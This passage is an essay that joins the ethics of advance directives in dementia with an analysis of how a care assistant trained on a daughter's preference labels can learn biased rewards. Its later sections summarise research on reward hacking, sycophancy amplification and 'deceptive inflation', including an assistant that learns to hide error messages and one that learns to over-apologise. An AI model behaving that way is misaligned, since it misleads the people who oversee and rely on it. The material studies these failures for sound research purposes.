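In *Life, Death, and Incompetent Patients* (1986), the law professor Rebecca Dresser had already argued against the idea that earlier convictions define a patient's present interests. On her account, what is good for a patient depends on what she can now experience and care about. Margo can no longer value having once made her own decisions, so she gains nothing when others honour them, and she may lose a great deal. The same reasoning can count against treatment. If a patient once asked for every possible intervention but now finds them a torment, Dresser would put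 her present suffering ahead of her earlier request.

The best answer is that people have interests in things they will never experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Dworkin's case of a sailor who cared about his wooden boat, which it makes sense to preserve for his sake even after he dies. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, describes someone who destroys the manuscript of an author's last book after dementia has made the author forget it. Most people would probably say this harms the author. If so, earlier interests count for something, but it doesn't follow that they outweigh a life Margo enjoys. Franklin-Hall, who is sympathetic to much of Dworkin's view, finds it implausible that the smallest gain in critical interests matters more than avoiding intense and prolonged pain.

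Dresser also questions whether the two Margos are the same person. She draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that identity over time comes in degrees and depends on connections such as memories, beliefs and intentions. Parfit imagines a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and has signed them over to the peasants. He makes his wife promise never to let him revoke the gift, telling her that if he loses his ideals, she should consider that he no longer exists. Dresser argues that if few connections remain between the Margo who signed and the Margo who paints, the earlier Margo has no more right than anyone else to decide what happens to the later one.

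This denies the premise that Margo is one person throughout, and Dworkin concedes that many of his conclusions would fail without it. But the objection covers fewer patients than it may seem to because, as Franklin-Hall notes, someone can lose a former value and still keep so much of her memory and personality that it would be hard to call her a different person. Ruth, for example, still knows her daughter and her own kitchen. The philosopher Jeff McMahan offers a weaker version that could apply to her. On his view, even if she remains the same individual, the special concern each of us has for our own past and future should fade as the psychological connections do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McMahan still sides with the earlier self in a case like Margo's, partly because he thinks a severely demented patient has no strong interest in living on.

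Another objection is that Margo signed without knowing how dementia would feel to her or what treatments would exist. The argument from autonomy can survive this, because competent people often make binding choices in ignorance, and Dworkin never assumed that they choose wisely. The objection is stronger against the argument from her own good. If Margo refused treatment because she expected to be miserable, she was wrong about the facts, and Franklin-Hall would discount a value judgment that relied on a false prediction. If she refused because she thought such a life unworthy of her however pleasant it was, being happy now does not show that she was wrong. The imagined directive gives no reason for the refusal, so we cannot tell which of these reasons she had.

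In *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) argues that others should *sometimes* disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. This conclusion is more moderate than some of her premises.

### Jaworska's reply

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska accepts more of Dworkin's framework. She agrees that convictions have a special authority, but thinks that many people with dementia still have convictions. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), she rejects his premises that these patients can no longer generate critical interests and no longer have the capacity for autonomy.

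Jaworska's argument depends on separating two abilities that Dworkin had combined, the ability to value something and the ability to act on one's values in a complicated world. Dementia may destroy the second and leave the first. A woman with moderate Alzheimer's disease may still believe that helping others is good, but be too confused to work out how to help anyone. In Jaworska's view, the woman's surrogate should work that out for her.

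Valuing something is more than wanting it. In Carter's summary, people think they are right to value what they value, their sense of self-worth depends on it, and it matters to them apart from how it makes them feel. People can value things in this way without having a view of their life as a whole. Jaworska describes Mr O'Connor, a deeply religious man who had found it unacceptable to take his own life or to withhold life-saving treatment. Alzheimer's disease gradually wore away most of his religious beliefs, and he then said, while grieving for his wife, that he was ready to die. Jaworska holds that his present values bear on what is best for him, as they would for anyone whose commitments had changed.

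This helps Margo only if she values her painting rather than merely enjoying it, and Firlik's account does not make clear which is true. Jaworska later lowered the requirement from valuing to caring, a lasting pattern of emotional attention to something. Margo could meet this requirement more easily. On this view, a person's former values take precedence only when she can no longer care about anything.

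The strongest answer to Jaworska is that it matters how the values changed. We usually follow a person's newer values because she has revised the old ones and could tell us why. But if Mr O'Connor can no longer understand his former faith, he has not revised it. The philosopher Dennis McKerlie, whom Franklin-Hall quotes, writes of such a patient that "the disease changed her mind". Franklin-Hall concludes that a former value still counts, alongside whatever the person cares about now, if she has lost the ability to reconsider it.

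Franklin-Hall also finds a puzzle in the lower requirement. In one example, Ms Bell, who has dementia, happily gives her neighbours heirlooms that she once wanted to keep in the family. At 85 she still cares about pleasing people, so on Jaworska's view her old wish does not count. If by 88 she no longer cares about anything, it counts again. It is odd that her old wish should stop counting and then count again because of changes that have nothing to do with the heirlooms.

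Carter considers another defence of Dworkin, that values expressed with dementia, like those expressed on a powerful hallucinogen, are not really the person's own because the mind has been altered. Carter replies that a drug wears off, whereas Margo will never recover and disown her contentment. Carter would ask whether Margo, still with dementia but able to reflect, would reject her present wish to live, and thinks that she would not. But a Margo who could reflect might start worrying about the shape of her life again, as she did when she signed. Carter dismisses this worry as moot because the real Margo will never regain that ability, even though the test already imagines her with it.

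### How views change with illness

Some evidence supports Dresser's doubts about foresight. People with disabilities often rate their lives higher than others expect. Dresser (*Treatment Decisions for Dementia Patients*, 2004) warns that healthy people may undervalue life with conditions they have never had, and cites evidence that family members underestimate their elderly relatives' quality of life. Kinchin found a similar gap between how people with dementia rate their own lives and how their proxies rate those lives.

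In the studies that Murali and colleagues reviewed, seriously ill patients often changed their treatment preferences, though the older people in Granada mostly kept theirs. Dresser cites an earlier study of people dying of cancer, which found that some of their old concerns became insignificant while matters they used to ignore became important.

People with dementia have described such changes themselves. Wendy Mitchell, who wrote a memoir while living with early-stage dementia, told her former self, "We would not get on now, you and I." She used to like the bustle of a city and now sometimes spent hours looking out of a window. Christine Bryden, another author with dementia whom Franklin-Hall quotes, felt more connected to other people and to God as her cognitive ability declined.

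Mitchell could still compare her old tastes with her new ones. A person with more advanced dementia may be content because she has discovered that life with the disease is better than she feared, or because she has forgotten what she feared and why. If she has forgotten, she never answered her earlier concern, and a follower of Dworkin can say that it still stands. She could rate her life highly in either case, so we can't tell from these findings which explanation is right. They are good evidence that a healthy person's forecast of misery is unreliable, but weaker evidence against someone who objected to dementia for other reasons.

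### Three versions of Ruth

Suppose Ruth hated television all her life and now enjoys it. Anna remembers that Ruth hated it, so she always taps for the radio. On Dresser's view this is a mistake, because Ruth's pleasure is what matters. Jaworska would probably agree, because Ruth still values and cares about things, and so her present outlook is the one that counts.

Dworkin would probably agree. Tastes are experiential interests, and Bae quotes him in *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives* as saying that people who do not share his tastes "are not making a mistake". Ruth's old dislike therefore gives Anna no reason to deny her a new pleasure. Dworkin would differ from the other two only if Ruth had thought a life spent in front of a screen was wasted and had asked Anna never to let her end up that way. If Ruth's tastes have simply changed, Anna's accurate memory leads her to an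 answer that all three would reject.

In the second version, Ruth agreed to cameras three years ago, when she understood them, and now hangs tea towels over them. For Dworkin, the answer depends on whether she is still in charge of her life, meaning that her choices are mostly stable and in character. If she is, she withdraws her agreement by covering the cameras. If she isn't, the agreement stands, provided that she made it with dementia in mind. Even then, it may bind Anna less than Margo's directive would bind a doctor, because Ruth only permitted the cameras, and Anna can choose not to use them without overriding anyone. If Ruth had instead *asked* for cameras so that she could stay at home, taking them down would go against her decision.

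Dresser would ask how the cameras help and harm Ruth now. Dresser has called it "nonsense" to claim that privacy affects the wellbeing of many patients with severe mental impairment, but if Ruth covers a lens, she may well mind being watched. Dresser would weigh that distress against the chance of quick help after a fall. If Ruth had once hated cameras and now ignored them, Dresser would presumably see little harm in leaving them on, whereas Franklin-Hall would still give some weight to the old objection.

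Jaworska would ask why Ruth uses the tea towel. If Ruth thinks it wrong for others to watch her undress, and is ashamed when they do, that is a value, and Anna should help her act on it. If she only dislikes the little red light, that is a preference, and tape over the light might satisfy it. Seana Shiffrin, another critic of Dworkin discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, would protect Ruth's choice in either case, because she thinks a key point of autonomy is control over one's own experience.

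In the third version, Ruth once refused sedation. She is now frightened and agitated most evenings, and her doctor has prescribed a calming drug. The app asks Anna whether the assistant should offer it. If Ruth had said, with dementia in mind, that she would rather be upset than drugged, then in Dworkin's view respecting her autonomy would mean withholding the drug once she could no longer direct her own life. Anna might find that unbearable and give Ruth the drug anyway, but she could not claim to be respecting Ruth's autonomy. If Ruth had only grumbled about pills, there would be no earlier decision to respect.

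Dresser would compare Ruth's evenings with and without the drug. That comparison does not always favour sedation, since a drug that stops the fear may also make her sleep through visits she enjoys. Jaworska would start from what Ruth still values. If being alert when Anna comes matters to Ruth, that is a reason for caution, whatever she said years ago. If Ruth can no longer value or care about anything, her earlier refusal regains its authority under Jaworska's theory, as it does under Dworkin's. But Jaworska also argues, in her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, that a patient's most vital present interests can outweigh even serious earlier ones. Relief from severe and lasting terror is plausibly one of those vital interests.

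### Accuracy depends on which answer counts

If Ruth's answers have changed, the accuracy of Anna's taps is undefined until someone says which answers count.

Suppose the app shows Anna 100 pairs, and Ruth's present choice differs from the one she would have made ten years ago in 30 of them. Anna picks the earlier Ruth's choice in all 30, and is right about 60 of the 70 that have not changed. She is therefore 90% accurate about the earlier Ruth and 60% accurate about the present one. A care worker who met Ruth three months ago gets only 50 of the unchanged pairs right, but picks the present choice in 27 of the changed ones, and so scores 77% for the present Ruth and 53% for the earlier one. Who counts as the better informant depends entirely on whether the developer measures against Ruth's earlier or present choices, and collecting more answers from either informant would not settle that.

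Clinical studies mostly avoid this problem because the patient and the surrogate answer at about the same time, usually while the patient still has capacity. When the scenario is dementia, the answer counted as correct is a competent person's view of a condition she has not yet reached. A surrogate with a perfect score would have predicted Margo's directive but might not have foreseen that she would be happy. When the person already has dementia, researchers compare the caregiver's answers with her present ones. In Reamy's study, agreement fell slightly each year, as one would expect if some caregivers kept faithfully describing the person they used to know.

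Some philosophers would replace both sets of answers with those of a hypothetical version of the person. Franklin-Hall imagines the person as she was just before her impairment, lets her observe and empathise with her present self, and asks what she would want if she were about to take that self's place. Carter instead imagines the present person with the ability to reflect. Either approach would define a true answer for Ruth, but nobody can interview the hypothetical Ruth, so a developer could not score Anna against her directly.

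Van der Weide, Lovink and colleagues (2025), in *How is autonomy supported for people with dementia*, carried out 24 interviews and eight observation sessions in four Dutch nursing-home units. They found that staff and relatives worked out what residents wanted by combining what they knew of the person's past with what they saw every day. This is sensible when caring for someone, but it means that Anna may be thinking of Ruth as she was last week when she taps about tea, and as she was twenty years ago when she taps about television. The app records both taps under the same date.

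## What a model learns from caregivers' labels

Suppose the developer has decided which of Ruth's choices count, and Anna's taps match them 68% of the time, the average the 2006 meta-analysis found for surrogates. How much the assistant can learn from Anna's taps then depends on what kinds of mistakes she makes in the other 32%.

### Slips and fixed mistakes

If every wrong tap is an independent slip, asking again helps. The app could show Anna the same pair several times and keep the answer she gives most often. Five showings would raise accuracy from 68% to 81%. Twenty-five would raise it to about 97%, because the most frequent answer would be wrong only if she slipped at least 13 times.

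If Anna instead always misjudges the same 32% of pairs, she gives the same wrong answer 25 times. Accuracy then stays at 68% however often the app asks.

Most caregivers are probably somewhere in between. The middle row of this table shows the case where Anna always misjudges a fifth of the pairs and mislabels the rest 15% of the time.

| Anna's mistakes | One answer is right | Two answers to the same pair agree | Majority of 25 is right |
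|---|---|---|---|
| Independent slips on every pair | 68% | 56% | 97% |
| A fifth of pairs always misjudged, slips on the rest | 68% | 80% | 80% |
| 32% of pairs always misjudged, no slips | 68% | 100% | 68% |

In the standard clinical design, a surrogate predicts each answer only once, so the 68% figure fits all three rows. A developer could learn which row is closest by showing Anna some pairs twice, far enough apart that she doesn't remember her first answer. High consistency alone would not show that her labels are accurate, since the row in which Anna contradicts herself most often ends up with the most accurate labels.

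An even split of taps is also ambiguous. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider a dataset in which each anonymous rater had to pick one of two options and half picked each. They prove that the data could come from raters who choose at random, from two equal groups with lasting, opposite preferences, or from raters who have no preference but had to tap something. Asking the same rater twice shows how much of the disagreement lasts, and a "neither" button shows how many raters have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on synthetic data. Anna's app doesn't repeat pairs or have a "neither" button, and Ruth may have no preference on many of its pairs.

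Many methods for cleaning up unreliable labels are built for scattered mistakes. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which several people label each comparison. It assumes that each comparison has one true answer, estimates the answers and each person's reliability together, and gives more weight to raters who usually agree with the estimated answers. This works well if people make mistakes on different comparisons. But if Anna and her brother both overrate safety and only a care worker sees how much Ruth values her privacy, the method would probably treat the siblings' shared answer as true and rate the care worker as unreliable.

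Removing bad raters is not an easy solution either. In one dataset that *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) analyses, raters' inconsistency varied smoothly, with no separate group of careless raters to exclude. A filter for inconsistency would also keep Anna's labels if they were perfectly consistent, regardless of what they reflected.

### A label as a mixture

The fixed mistakes need a model of their own. A simple one treats each tap as a blend of what Ruth wants and what Anna wants:

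label score = (1 − m) × Ruth's score + m × Anna's score

Here m is the share of Anna's own preferences in her labels. If m is 0, she taps exactly as Ruth would, and if it is 1, she follows only her own preferences.

Suppose only safety and privacy matter. Ruth gives safety a weight of 1 and privacy a weight of 2, while Anna gives them 3 and 1. If m is 0.5, the reward model learns the average of their weights, which is 2 for safety and 1.5 for privacy.

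Suppose a kitchen camera adds 2 points of safety and takes away 2 points of privacy, while having no camera scores 0. For Ruth the camera scores 1 × 2 − 2 × 2 = −2, so she would rather not have it. In the reward model it scores 2 × 2 − 1.5 × 2 = +1, so the camera goes in. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, Ruth would choose the camera 12% of the time, and Anna taps for it 73% of the time.

The camera's score in the reward model is 6m − 2, which is positive when m exceeds one third, so this can happen without Anna's preferences dominating. A share of about that size is realistic. In the study of couples by Batteux and colleagues, people's own preferences had about three tenths of the weight in what they chose for their partners, which corresponds to an m of roughly 0.3. This figure leaves out any mistakes about what the partner wanted.

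The resulting errors are easy to miss. Suppose a device adds s points of safety and removes p points of privacy. Ruth accepts it if s is more than 2p, but the reward model scores installing it above not installing it if s is more than 0.75p. Ruth's choice and the model's scores match for a smoke alarm, which removes almost no privacy, and for a bathroom camera that adds almost no safety. They differ only when s is between 0.75p and 2p, where the model scores installing higher and Ruth would refuse. If a developer's test contained few such devices, the model would look accurate.

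More taps make the model's estimate more precise but don't bring it closer to Ruth's own preference. After ten taps on the camera, the share in favour has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so the estimate may still be somewhat uncertain. After a thousand taps, the standard error is 1.4 points and the estimate has settled at 73%.

A single m is a simplification. m is probably higher for monitoring than for drinks, because Anna has little at stake in whether her mother drinks tea or coffee and a good deal in whether a camera saves her a trip across town. Learning from comparisons would also have a limit even if Ruth did all the tapping herself. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) proves that training on comparisons alone can leave a model far from the best one, even with unlimited, error-free data, because a comparison records which option won but not by how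 much.

### What the taps leave undetermined

A developer who suspects a mixture cannot work out Ruth's weights from the taps alone, even knowing that Anna's own weights are exactly 3 and 1. Each row below produces the same learned weights of 2 and 1.5.

| Anna's share, m | Ruth's weights (safety, privacy) | The camera's score for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 1.5 | +1 |
| 0.25 | 1.67, 1.67 | 0 |
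| 0.5 | 1, 2 | −2 |
| 0.67 | 0, 2.5 | −5 |

All four rows give the same probability for every tap Anna could make, yet Ruth would welcome the camera if the first row were true and hate it if the last were. No amount of this kind of data can determine m, so statisticians call it non-identifiable. Ordinary reward modelling leaves m out, which in practice amounts to assuming the first row.

The same problem arises when raters are careless instead of biased. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) gives an example of two users who both choose the first of two chatbots' answers 60% of the time. One pays full attention and prefers the first chatbot's answer 60% of the time. The other always prefers it, but pays attention only a fifth of the time and otherwise picks at random. Cai and Li suggest using outside knowledge to tell the users apart, for instance that the first chatbot is unlikely to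 be so much better that a user would always prefer its answers.

An earlier paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), proves the general result. It divides a person into a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions, including any biases. It shows that any behaviour fits any reward function, given a suitable planner. Anna's taps fit a daughter who reports her mother's wishes perfectly as well as they fit one who always reports the opposite.

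Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the second daughter. Reversing both what a person wants and how she pursues it gives an explanation about as simple as the original, and some of the simplest explanations are useless, such as that she wants whatever she does. This part of the argument is not fully formal, because how simple an explanation is depends on the language used to describe it. Still, their conclusion fits Anna's case well. To infer preferences from behaviour, someone has to add what they call normative assumptions, which observation can't supply. People make such assumptions about each other all the time and often agree on them, which is why the second daughter seems absurd.

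Economists who infer preferences from choices face the same difficulty. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices become informative about a person's beliefs when her goal is clear, as when a player who is serving wants to win the game. It also warns that a model built on a wrong assumption can fit the observed choices perfectly and still get the person's rewards wrong. So even if a reward model predicts Anna's taps very well, its accuracy is no evidence that m is small.

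### What extra information would help

Experiments can sometimes reveal a bias that observation misses. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study people who learn by trial and error but misperceive some of the results. For example, a diner to whom half of all good meals taste bad chooses restaurants exactly as an ordinary diner would in a town with half as many good meals, so somebody who sees only where she eats can only guess which kind of diner she is. Serving her a run of bad meals would not reveal her bias, since both kinds of diner would notice that the meals were bad. It can reveal confirmation bias, where a person discounts evidence against what she already believes. After enough bad meals, an ordinary diner leaves, while a diner with strong confirmation bias keeps coming back.

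Anna may have some of both. If she overrates the camera because she ignores evidence that it upsets her mother, showing her more of that evidence could change her taps and expose the bias. If she simply sleeps better with the camera on, her taps may not change, and would look the same as those of a daughter who knows her mother doesn't mind.

A developer can also try to change m by changing the question. Suppose that asking Anna to predict Ruth's choice, instead of asking which behaviour she prefers, lowers m from 0.5 to 0.2. Her taps would then imply weights of 1.4 for safety and 1.8 for privacy, and the camera's score would fall from +1 to −0.8. In this example, the new wording alone is enough to keep the camera out. If the developer can assume that the prediction question moves Anna's answers towards Ruth's preferences, the change also shows the direction in which Ruth's weights lie, but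 not how far away they are. The new weights would be Ruth's own only if m had fallen to zero, which the evidence on projection makes unlikely.

A little information from Ruth herself helps much more. Suppose the developer knows Anna's own weights and finds that Ruth is indifferent about a door sensor that adds 2 points of safety and takes away 1 point of privacy. Privacy must then matter twice as much to Ruth as safety. Only the row with m at 0.5 fits, so the developer learns both m and Ruth's weights. Real answers are noisier, so a developer would need several.

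One study suggests that Ruth would not have to answer every comparison herself to make a large difference. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) had language models guess the preferences of fictional people from short profiles, then replaced the guesses on a selected 20% of comparisons with the true labels. Training on this mixed data closed 75% to 86% of the gap in predictive performance between training on guesses alone and training on true labels alone. These figures might not carry over to caregivers, because a language model's mistakes may be less consistently biased in one direction than a daughter's.

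Extra information can also come from people other than the person served. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adds a model of cognitive bias that adjusts the rater's assumed rationality for each question. With three-quarters of the labels biased, this method reached 67.6% accuracy on one set of questions and 49.2% on another, while standard training reached about 2% and 10%. A developer could similarly give less weight to Anna's taps about monitoring, where she has more at stake, than to her taps about tea. The training would then include the kind of judgment about Anna that Armstrong and Mindermann say somebody has to make.

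Asking Anna more detailed questions would not be enough. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that comparisons alone can't determine both an answer's average score and how much its scores vary, but that they can when combined with two questions about whether the answer meets a fixed standard. Anna's answers to such questions would give a fuller picture of the mixture, but they would still not reveal m.

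When the data can't single out the right reward function, a system can take all the possible ones into account, and *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes an approach of this kind. In Ruth's case, a cautious system would consider all four rows of the table. She would gain at most 1 point from the camera and could lose 5, so the system would leave it out until someone has asked her.

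### Several caregivers in one dataset

Anna might share the app with her brother Peter and a care worker. If the company stores their taps without recording who made each one, the reward model learns a single set of scores from three people who may disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the answers but is missing from the training data. The rater's identity is a common example. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, standard training ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating another option.

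Under this rule, whoever taps most has the most influence. Suppose only the night carer, who supplies a fifth of the taps, sees that the camera's light frightens Ruth at three in the morning. The other carers' taps would still outweigh hers. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a similar case in which a college advice chatbot, trained on feedback from mostly wealthy students, learns to say little about grants for poorer ones.

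The Borda count also ignores much of how strongly people feel. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about long and short summaries, adapted here to Ruth's afternoons. Anna scores company all afternoon at 4, an hour of company at 1 and none at 0. Peter scores no company at 4, an hour at 1 and all afternoon at 0. The care worker gives 1 to an hour and 0 to the other two. On average, all afternoon and none each score 1.33 and an hour scores 1, but pooled training ranks the hour first because Anna and Peter each rank it second and the care worker ranks it first. Ruth's own view has no part in this result, though an hour may seem a sensible compromise.

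The result can even depend on which pairs the app shows. In another example by Shirali and colleagues, two groups of raters disagree about which of two options is better. Raising a third option's share of the alternatives from 2% to 4% changes which of the first two ranks higher, even with unlimited data. A developer who adds a few more pairs about door sensors could therefore unknowingly change how the assistant ranks cameras.

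Raters can exploit the rule too. If Peter wants a camera most and a door sensor second, he can help the camera by tapping against the sensor every time, which lowers the sensor's Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters in general have this incentive. This kind of voting seems a real possibility in a family already arguing about Ruth's care.

Recording who made each tap removes much of the confusion. Shirali and colleagues show that no method can learn the average of the raters' scores from anonymous taps, but that knowing which pairs of taps came from the same person allows a partial correction, even without names. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead train a model to give each option a range of scores, so that developers can take a wide range as a sign that something unrecorded affects the answers. Pooling also confuses one person's mixed tastes with a disagreement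 between people. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes how Dumoulin and colleagues found that a model trained on one rater who liked both short and long texts behaved very differently from a model trained on two raters who each liked one kind.

The company may also pool taps from thousands of households to train the model that every new customer starts with. Projection would partly cancel out across families, but a bias that most caregivers share, such as adult children's bias towards monitoring, would remain. The pooled model would probably start out favouring cameras in every home.

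### What the caregiver can see

So far we have assumed that Anna knows what each behaviour does. In practice she sees only an evening summary in the app, while most of what the assistant does happens in a kitchen across town. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF learns from raters who see only part of what happens. These raters fill in the rest from their beliefs, so training favours the behaviour that looks best to them, which may not be the best behaviour.

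Suppose the assistant can remind Ruth to drink in two ways. She drinks after either reminder, which is worth 10 points to her. The first reminder is quiet and the summary shows nothing afterward, so Anna thinks there is only a 50% chance that her mother drank and values the reminder at 5. The second makes Ruth say aloud that she has finished her glass. This annoys her, which subtracts 3 points and leaves 7. Anna sees the confirmation but no sign of annoyance, so she values this reminder at 10. She taps for the second reminder, and training makes the assistant use it more often.

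Lang and colleagues name two things that go wrong here. In deceptive inflation, the system looks better to the rater while she overestimates it more, as Anna does when she misses the annoyance. In overjustification, the system makes the rater underestimate it less but makes the actual result worse, as when it bothers Ruth to produce evidence for Anna. They prove that at least one of the two must occur if what the rater sees follows reliably from what happens and training leads to behaviour that looks best to the rater but isn't. Neither requires an intention to deceive. In their example, an assistant that installs software learns to hide error messages because the user rates a clean log more highly.

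The gap would disappear if Anna knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly about it. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic and cite later experiments in which similar behaviour emerged when raters had limited information or time. A daughter labelling pairs at the end of a working day has limited information and limited time.

One remedy is to account for what the rater cannot see when training the model. Lang and colleagues tried this in four toy cases where ordinary training failed. It produced the best behaviour in three, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. The remedy has a limit similar to the one for m. If two outcomes always look the same to the rater, the model cannot learn from her labels how much better one is than the other. For example, if Anna never sees her mother's annoyance, the model cannot learn from Anna's taps how bad it is.

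The app could show Anna more, for example by recording Ruth's tone of voice, but Ruth may dislike the extra monitoring itself. Asking Ruth whether the reminder annoyed her would reveal the same thing less intrusively.

Replacing Anna with an automatic judge might not close the gap. *CriticHack* (2026) tested models that compute robots' rewards from images. In a task with a drawer, one published method's success detector reported success in a larger share of attempts with the wrong object than of successful attempts. A detector that uses a kitchen camera to judge whether Ruth has had her drink could make similar mistakes.

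### Why optimisation enlarges a small bias

A slight lean in Anna's taps can become a strong lean in the assistant's behaviour. For the penalised reward that tuning maximises, the best solution has a simple form:

π(x) is proportional to π₀(x) × exp(r(x) / β)

As before, β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from π₀, the assistant before tuning. Suppose π₀ is equally likely to check on Ruth or leave her alone. Anna taps for checking 55% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 0.2 points for checking. Ruth would choose checking 45% of the time.

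| Penalty strength, β | Checks when trained on Anna's taps | Checks if trained on Ruth's choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 2% |

With β at 1, the assistant reproduces each woman's choices. As the penalty weakens, a difference of 10 percentage points between mother and daughter grows to 96.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this. Training makes a behaviour more common when it is overrepresented among high-reward outputs. They applied this result to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts they tested, publicly available reward models gave higher average scores to answers that agreed with the mistake than to answers that corrected it. They then had a chatbot generate several answers to each prompt and kept the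 one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others, so optimisation amplified a bias already in the reward rather than creating one.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worst when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, because people favour answers that match their own beliefs. Anna is in this position whenever she tells the assistant what she thinks her mother needs and then rates what it does in response. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward, just large enough to stop the unwanted behaviour from becoming more common than it was before training. This could stop training from increasing the number of checks Ruth's assistant makes, but it would hold them at the original assistant's level, which may not be the level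 Ruth wants.

Stronger optimisation can also turn a useful score into a harmful one. Suppose the assistant decides how many hours a day to monitor Ruth, and that h hours add 4√h points of safety and remove h points of privacy. Each extra hour then adds less safety than the last. The weights from the camera example give the following scores.

| Hours of monitoring a day | Score in the reward model | Value to Ruth |
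|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 7 | 10.7 | −3.4 |

The first hour of monitoring raises both the reward model's score and the value to Ruth. After that, the score keeps rising until about seven hours, but the value to Ruth falls, and by then she is worse off than with no monitoring. A developer who looked only at the score would think training was going well throughout. This is the over-optimisation that Lambert warns about, and here it comes entirely from Anna's share of the weights.

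Reward models also contain accidental errors, which optimisation exploits too. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that gave high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model apologised more and more until its training collapsed. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that mistakes about the highest-scoring outputs cause most of the harm. A reward model with such mistakes can look acceptable under light optimisation but fail under strong optimisation. One that ranks only the top tenth of outputs correctly can guide training nearly as well as a perfect one. Good average accuracy on Anna's three hundred pairs is therefore weak evidence that the reward model is right about the few behaviours that training will end up favouring.

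Developers can limit the damage by optimising less or by collecting new labels as the assistant changes. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gap between the learned score and real quality grows predictably with stronger optimisation, and that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows this growth, though each round helps less than the one before. New taps from Anna would correct the model's errors about her, such as a fondness for apologies. But they would contain the same share of her own preferences as the old ones, so the assistant would still settle on about seven hours.

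## Existing systems that depend on caregivers

Ruth's assistant is invented, but several research groups have built systems that learn from relatives' or care workers' answers. Most of these systems learn to recognise what someone who doesn't speak is feeling or asking for, from examples labelled by a caregiver, rather than learning preferences. Other systems, including ordinary chatbots, depend on caregivers because the caregiver often types the question.

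### Relatives label sounds

People who speak few or no words still make many sounds, and those who live with them often learn what the sounds mean. *ReCANVo* (Johnson, Narain and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset that could help train software to interpret these sounds too. It contains 7,077 squeals, grunts, yells and other vocalisations from eight people aged 6 to 23, who each had fewer than ten spoken words. Their diagnoses included autism, cerebral palsy and genetic disorders.

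The researchers posted each family a phone with a labelling app and a small recorder, which most of the eight participants could wear on their clothes. During the day, a parent or other close relative tapped a label when the person made a sound. If a boy made a noise and gestured towards a cup, his mother would tap "request". Every family also had five other labels: delight, frustration, social, self-talk (contented sounds made to oneself) and dysregulation (general distress or discomfort, often without an obvious cause). Families could add up to four more from a list, such as "help" or "yes". The researchers then matched the taps to sounds recorded at around the same time and listened to every clip.

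Unlike Anna's taps, which record what she prefers, a ReCANVo label records what a relative thinks a sound expresses, so it is closer to an answer to "how is she feeling?" The relative also has less at stake, though perhaps still something, since a request calls for a response and self-talk doesn't.

The labelled sounds are probably easier to interpret than those of an ordinary day. Relatives labelled sounds only when they had a free moment and felt confident about the label, so the dataset leaves out the sounds that puzzled them and probably many from the most hectic moments. They also gave each sound a single label, even if it seemed to express both frustration and a request. A device in daily use would have to deal with all of these sounds.

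Classifiers trained on such labels do clearly better than guessing. *Personalized Modeling of Real-World Vocalizations from Nonverbal Individuals* (Narain, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) describes separate models for three people, each trained to sort one person's sounds into five categories. The models' average recall, the share of each category's sounds they identified averaged over the categories, was 0.75, 0.53 and 0.79, where guessing would give 0.2. The team also built an app that translates the sounds in real time. *Modeling Real-World Affective and Communicative Nonverbal Vocalizations From Minimally Speaking Individuals* (Narain, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) extends the work to all eight people, with four or five categories each, and reports better-than-chance results for every person.

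Data from other people seem to help little. *Transfer Learning with Real-World Nonverbal Vocalizations from Minimally Speaking Individuals* describes networks trained on six audio datasets and then fine-tuned for each person. These networks outperformed ones trained only on that person's sounds in two of eight cases. For now, a new user of such a device would probably need a relative to label a fresh set of sounds.

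A model can also learn to predict the label from something other than the voice. In *A Vocal-Cue Interpreter for Minimally Verbal Individuals*, Dutta, Jayasekara and colleagues (2024) found that their first models did much better on clips from recording sessions that had also supplied training clips. They suspected the models were using background noise. If most of the sounds recorded at dinner are requests, for instance, a model can predict "request" from the clatter of plates. The researchers therefore kept some whole sessions out of training. On their final test, the best models scored 0.71 for one person and 0.58 for another on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed sounds and false alarms.

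### What a correct answer means

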